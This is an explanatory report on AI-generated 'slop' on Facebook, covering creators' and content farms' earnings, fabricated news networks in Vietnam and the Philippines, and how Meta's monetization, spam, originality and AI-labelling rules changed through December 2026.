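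He said that Page earned him about $1,500 a month from Meta's Content Monetization program, into which Facebook had merged its earlier payments. Rahman had told the BBC that a Page with 300,000 followers could make $1,000 a month from Western viewers. These figures are roughly $8 and $3 a month per 1,000 followers. The two men spoke to different reporters and gave amounts of the same order, which is mildly reassuring, but the BBC could not verify any creator's earnings.

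Koebler drew these cases together in 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* in November 2025, after X added a feature showing where accounts were based. "MAGA Nadine" turned out to be in Morocco and "Ivanka News" in Nigeria. He argued that social media companies were funding almost all of this through payments to creators. The following March, X's head of product announced that the company would pay more for views from a creator's home region, to discourage foreigners from chasing American attention. Elon Musk, who owns X, paused the plan within hours, according to the newsletter Indicator. The plan suggests that Koebler was right about the incentive. Young Macedonians were already making money from American politics about a decade ago, before AI slop.

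### The return of the content farm

Koebler's claim about funding fits the bonus programs better than the content farms, which had grown much larger by 2026. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes 340 Facebook Pages, run largely from Vietnam, that post AI-written stories about politics, celebrities and sport. The stories lead to websites of fabricated news. Advertisers, including Canadian companies and public bodies that didn't know it, pay for space on those sites through Google's systems and other automated exchanges.

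The network published 355,296 posts between the start of 2025 and the time of the study, including 3,919 on 4 May 2026 alone. In total, the posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. That average is far lower than what the carved-dog posts drew, but an operator can rely heavily on volume instead of big hits. The Pages often reused one invented story for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

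The researchers checked 5,894 posts on the network's Canadian news Pages and found that 54% were false or unsupported. These posts typically added an invented quotation or statistic to a real subject. The percentage applies only to those Pages, and the other posts could still be AI-written and earn money from the same adverts.

AFP found a similar operation in Australia, where Pages with names like "Swimming Secrets" began with sports news and moved on to politics. The Globe Post's *‘Industrial’ Clickbait Disinformation Targets Australian Politics* (2026) attributes Vietnam's long-standing click-farming business to cheap labour and electricity.

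Some slop targets people in poorer countries rather than rich ones. *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) describes a Page called "PH News Now" on which an AI-generated newsreader promised Filipino parents up to 10,000 pesos for school supplies. No such grant existed, but the six clips Docot identified together had more than 1.5 million views.

Americans do this work as well. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) reports on a Mississippi man who uses AI to help write fictional Facebook posts that provoke outrage. The income in the title is his own claim, as are most of the other creators' figures. If it is accurate, the most successful creators could make a good living from slop almost anywhere, although cheap labour explains why others accept a few dollars for a picture.

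## What Meta said and did, and how its rules changed

Meta's position in 2024 was that Facebook allowed AI-generated images, that the company encouraged creators to use AI tools, and that the performance bonus it paid these creators was working as intended if the engagement was authentic. It removed some Pages after reporters asked about them, but for breaking its spam rules, not for posting AI images.

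Engagement can be "authentic" even when the people reacting have misunderstood the post, so the carpenters who earnestly criticised an AI-generated deck would presumably have counted. If Koebler was right that bots were boosting the bizarre pictures, Meta may have been paying for engagement it meant to exclude, and could have fixed that by catching more bots. But if the audience was mostly human, the bonus was working as designed when it rewarded these pictures.

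There are good reasons to allow the pictures. An image can be bizarre without deceiving anyone, and few people would believe a picture of Christ as a crustacean. A ban would also stop illustrators and small shops from using the same tools for ordinary work, and it would be hard to enforce fairly. Meta finds AI images partly through signals that software leaves in the file. It says on a help page that a photo editor may leave one even when it uses AI only to change an image's size or colour. A ban based on those signals could take down real photographs.

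But these arguments support letting people post AI images much more than they support Facebook paying for them, since an illustrator can still post without pay.

### Hosting, recommending and paying

Meta can leave a post up without recommending it. The Page's followers can still see the post, but it reaches fewer of the non-followers who helped the carved dogs go viral. Even when Meta recommends a post, it pays for it only if the Page has joined a payment program and the post is eligible.

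Withholding payment and limiting recommendations affect slop businesses differently. A creator who relies on Facebook's payments loses money either way, because fewer recommendations usually mean fewer paid views. A content farm relies on its own adverts, so it can do without Meta's payments but not without reach. Limiting recommendations therefore hurts more of these businesses than withholding payment does, and it is less drastic than removing posts.

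### The advisers who stopped hearing from Facebook

Koebler had trouble finding out how Meta made such decisions. When he was reporting *Has Facebook Stopped Trying?* in June 2024, the company did not answer his detailed questions, including one about AI spam, and declined to let him interview its safety staff on the record. He turned to academics who once had some insight into the company.

In spring 2018, Zuckerberg invited more than a dozen academics to dinners at his home to discuss election disinformation, hate speech and other problems. Danielle Citron, a University of Virginia law professor who had advised Facebook on intimate images shared without consent, told 404 Media that she had not worked with the company in any meaningful way since that year. Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who wrote a book about content moderators, had not heard from Facebook in about four years. Another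 researcher, who was not named, said the company no longer answered emails.

Roberts thought executives saw moderation as a cost with no financial return. Many advertisers had gone back to X even after Musk publicly swore at those who left, so in her view Meta had little reason to fear the consequences of moderating less. One of the unnamed researchers suspected that the political backlash against moderation, and against people who study it, was partly responsible.

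Meta replied that it had around 40,000 people working on safety and security, compared with 20,000 in 2018, and many more human moderators. That could be true even if the company had stopped consulting outsiders. But figures for only two dates don't show whether staffing had peaked and then fallen, and Meta did not say how many people worked on spam. The academics' evidence is also limited. Citron's work with Facebook concerned sexual abuse, so the company's losing touch with her is weak evidence of how it handled pictures of log cabins.

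### AI labels, and the exemption for images

A video made without AI strongly influenced Meta's policy of labelling AI content. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted real footage of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke no rule, but in February 2024 it recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, from May 2024 the company labelled content when it detected a standard AI signal in the file or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI.

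Between 1 and 29 October 2024, more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook displayed the label, which appeared over 380 billion times in total. Meta gives Facebook's daily audience as more than 2 billion people in *Cracking down on spammy content to make it easier to break through* (2025), so the average user would have had the label on screen about six times a day. Users clicked or otherwise acted on it about once in every 15,000 appearances.

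Those numbers show that labels were common, but Meta gave no estimate of how much AI content it had missed, so they can't show whether most of it was labelled. Koebler had written in June that the overwhelming majority of AI images on the platform were unlabelled. Meta also counted a view whenever the label loaded, whether or not the user noticed it.

Meta required people to disclose realistic AI video and audio, but as late as April 2026 it was telling users that the requirement "does not apply to images". One of its examples of a post that needed no label was a picture of a person riding a bull. Facebook might still label a picture of a carved dog itself if it found a signal of AI use in the file.

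The weakness extended beyond pictures. In a 2026 case about the conflict between Israel and Iran, the Oversight Board found that Meta's labelling relied on people disclosing their own use of AI and was not robust enough. The Board wanted the post labelled "High Risk AI" because it could mislead the public at a critical time, but did not call for its removal because it posed no risk of imminent physical harm or violence. The Board also urged Meta to do more about deceptive AI content from abusive networks of accounts and Pages.

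### The Content Monetization program

While adding labels, Facebook also made it easier to earn money. In October 2024, it began merging its payments into the Content Monetization program. By March 2025, it had invited one million creators to the trial version, according to Fortune (2025). Over the following year, the program was to replace the performance bonus and two schemes that paid creators from adverts on their videos.

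Public photos and text posts could earn money as well as videos, so people could still be paid for AI pictures after the performance bonus ended. Earnings depended on engagement, views and plays. Fortune reported that Facebook had struggled to attract creators and in January had offered $5,000 bonuses to people who already had a presence on other platforms.

### Measures against spam and copying

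Meta then began to restrict which accounts could earn money. In April 2025, Meta announced in *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* that accounts that flooded the feed or gamed its software would get fewer views and less money. The targets included posts with captions that were long and distracting or unrelated to the picture, and networks of accounts working together.

Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* pointed out that the announcement did not mention AI-generated spam. Social Media Today said this looked like an oversight, but added that Meta might find it awkward to restrict AI while encouraging people to use it.

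The measures could still catch some AI slop. A picture of a crab-shaped Jesus captioned "Made it with my own hands!" might break the rule on irrelevant captions. That rule would not cover the same caption on a picture of a carved dog, because the caption is relevant, though false.

In July 2025, Meta announced that accounts which kept reusing other people's content would lose access to monetization and that Facebook would show their later posts to fewer people. Tubefilter's *The fight against “unoriginal” content (including AI slop) is coming to Facebook* presented this as a measure against slop. However, in the passage it quotes, Meta complains about the same meme or video appearing repeatedly, sometimes from accounts posing as its creator. Search Engine Journal also connected the change to AI slop, but Meta had not banned AI content and targeted it only by implication.

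A rule against reposting is poorly suited to stopping people who can generate new images. If Koebler was right that Facebook's software treats each variation of a picture as new, the July measures may even have given spammers another reason to use AI.

### Original content and qualified views

In March 2026, Meta tried to define originality more clearly in *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026). Content counts as original if the owner of a profile or Page filmed or "produced" it directly. Copies and posts with minor edits, such as a new border or a change of speed, do not count. Accounts that mainly post unoriginal material can lose recommendations and payment, though they can appeal.

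The text does not mention AI, so the status of a generated picture is unclear. Someone who types a prompt could say that they produced the result. The fake carved dogs are harder to classify because they closely followed Michael Jones's photograph, but the generator had redrawn the whole scene. Meta could call them duplicates, though its examples don't make clear whether they would count.

Meta reported that views of original Reels, its short videos, roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 from a year earlier, and that it had removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators during 2025. Neither figure measures AI slop, because a Page that posts AI-generated kitchens doesn't impersonate anyone, and Meta did not report how views of unoriginal content had changed.

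Meta also gave creators more information about their pay. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* describes a new count of "qualified views", which are views of content eligible to earn money. Creators can see their approximate earnings per 1,000 qualified views and find out why other views earned nothing. A tutor selling a course could now show students a real rate, but only for one account and without showing how Facebook calculated it.

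### The rule of 2 December 2026

Meta finally addressed unlabelled AI pictures directly on 2 December 2026. Facebook now limits the reach of realistic AI content that its creator has not disclosed. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta as saying it will notify the creator, who can then add the label or request a review. Facebook can restrict the whole profile or Page of a creator who repeatedly fails to disclose AI content.

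The rule covers still images. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* quotes Meta's test, which is whether someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", and reports that Meta's policy page applies the same rules to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. This ends the exemption that was still on Meta's help page in April. Cartoons and other clearly stylised work remain exempt, as do minor edits such as background blur.

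Meta does not remove the pictures. Lacsina explains in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that the restriction applies only to recommendations. The quoted parts of Meta's announcement do not withdraw payment. A creator who hides the use of AI will probably still earn less because fewer people will see the post, but one who adds the label can keep the same reach. KBY Technologies quotes Instagram's assurance that it "does not penalize content on the basis of an AI label".

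The carved dogs and the unfinished deck would now need a label because people mistook them for real photographs, and so would most of the AI houses. Shrimp Jesus probably would not, however detailed the image, because it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably mistake it for a photograph of something real. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Instagram will likewise not require labels on obviously unreal material, such as animated dramas about cruel fruit. The rule also covers only images, video and audio, so an AI-written news story would not need a label unless it came with a realistic AI picture.

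Facebook is also replacing its "AI creator" tag with one that reads "AI-generated Page". The new tag is for Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person, and Facebook will limit the reach of those that don't use it. Despite its name, the tag doesn't appear to be required for a Page that posts only AI-generated log cabins.

To find AI-generated pictures, Meta relies on information that AI tools attach to files, so anyone who removes it may escape detection. KBY Technologies quotes Meta's admission that it is "not possible to label every AI-generated image, video, or audio". Honest creators therefore have a good reason to label their pictures, but careful spammers may do better by removing the attached information. Harrison Dupré also doubted that Meta would enforce the rule well, citing Futurism's findings that Meta had failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse.

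Meta had already committed to clearer labelling in Europe. In July, Reinisch (2026), its vice-president of public policy there, confirmed in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the company would sign a European code on AI-generated content. That may have encouraged the December rule, although KBY Technologies found that Meta's pages named no country.

Familiar kinds of AI slop were still circulating when the rule arrived. In Spider's Web's *Mam dość papki na Facebooku. Meta wreszcie ucina zasięgi* (2026), published the next day, a Polish journalist complained that two minutes of scrolling would turn up fake photographs of old people with hundredth-birthday cakes, or touching stories about craftsmen who did not exist. It was too soon to tell whether the rule would make such posts less common.

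### What Facebook went on paying for

Facebook's total payments rose despite the tighter rules. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, which implies about $2.2 billion in 2024. The total covers all creators, and Meta does not disclose how much went to people posting AI slop. Outsiders cannot work out that share from the Pages they see, because creators joined by invitation and Facebook published no payment formula.

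They can sometimes see whether a Page is eligible for payment. In October 2026, the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files published Docot's review of its records. He found at least five Pages with active monetization status even though VERA Files had repeatedly flagged them for spreading disinformation. These were in addition to "PH News Now", the Page whose AI newsreader offered parents a non-existent school grant. That Page began posting those clips less than two weeks after it was created, and it uploaded each one twice.

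Docot takes active status to mean that Meta was still paying the Pages. That is likely but not certain, because a Page can be eligible without earning much, and the status does not show which posts made money. His finding also does not establish that all five Pages used AI. Five Pages are too few to show how often Meta's checks fail, particularly since they came from one organisation's records.

The review shows that repeated warnings about a Page did not reliably end its eligibility. Two of the five Pages, "Pinoy Trend" and "Masang Pilipino", had been eligible since 2019 and remained so after the measures of 2025 and March 2026, under which spammers and copycats risked losing payment.
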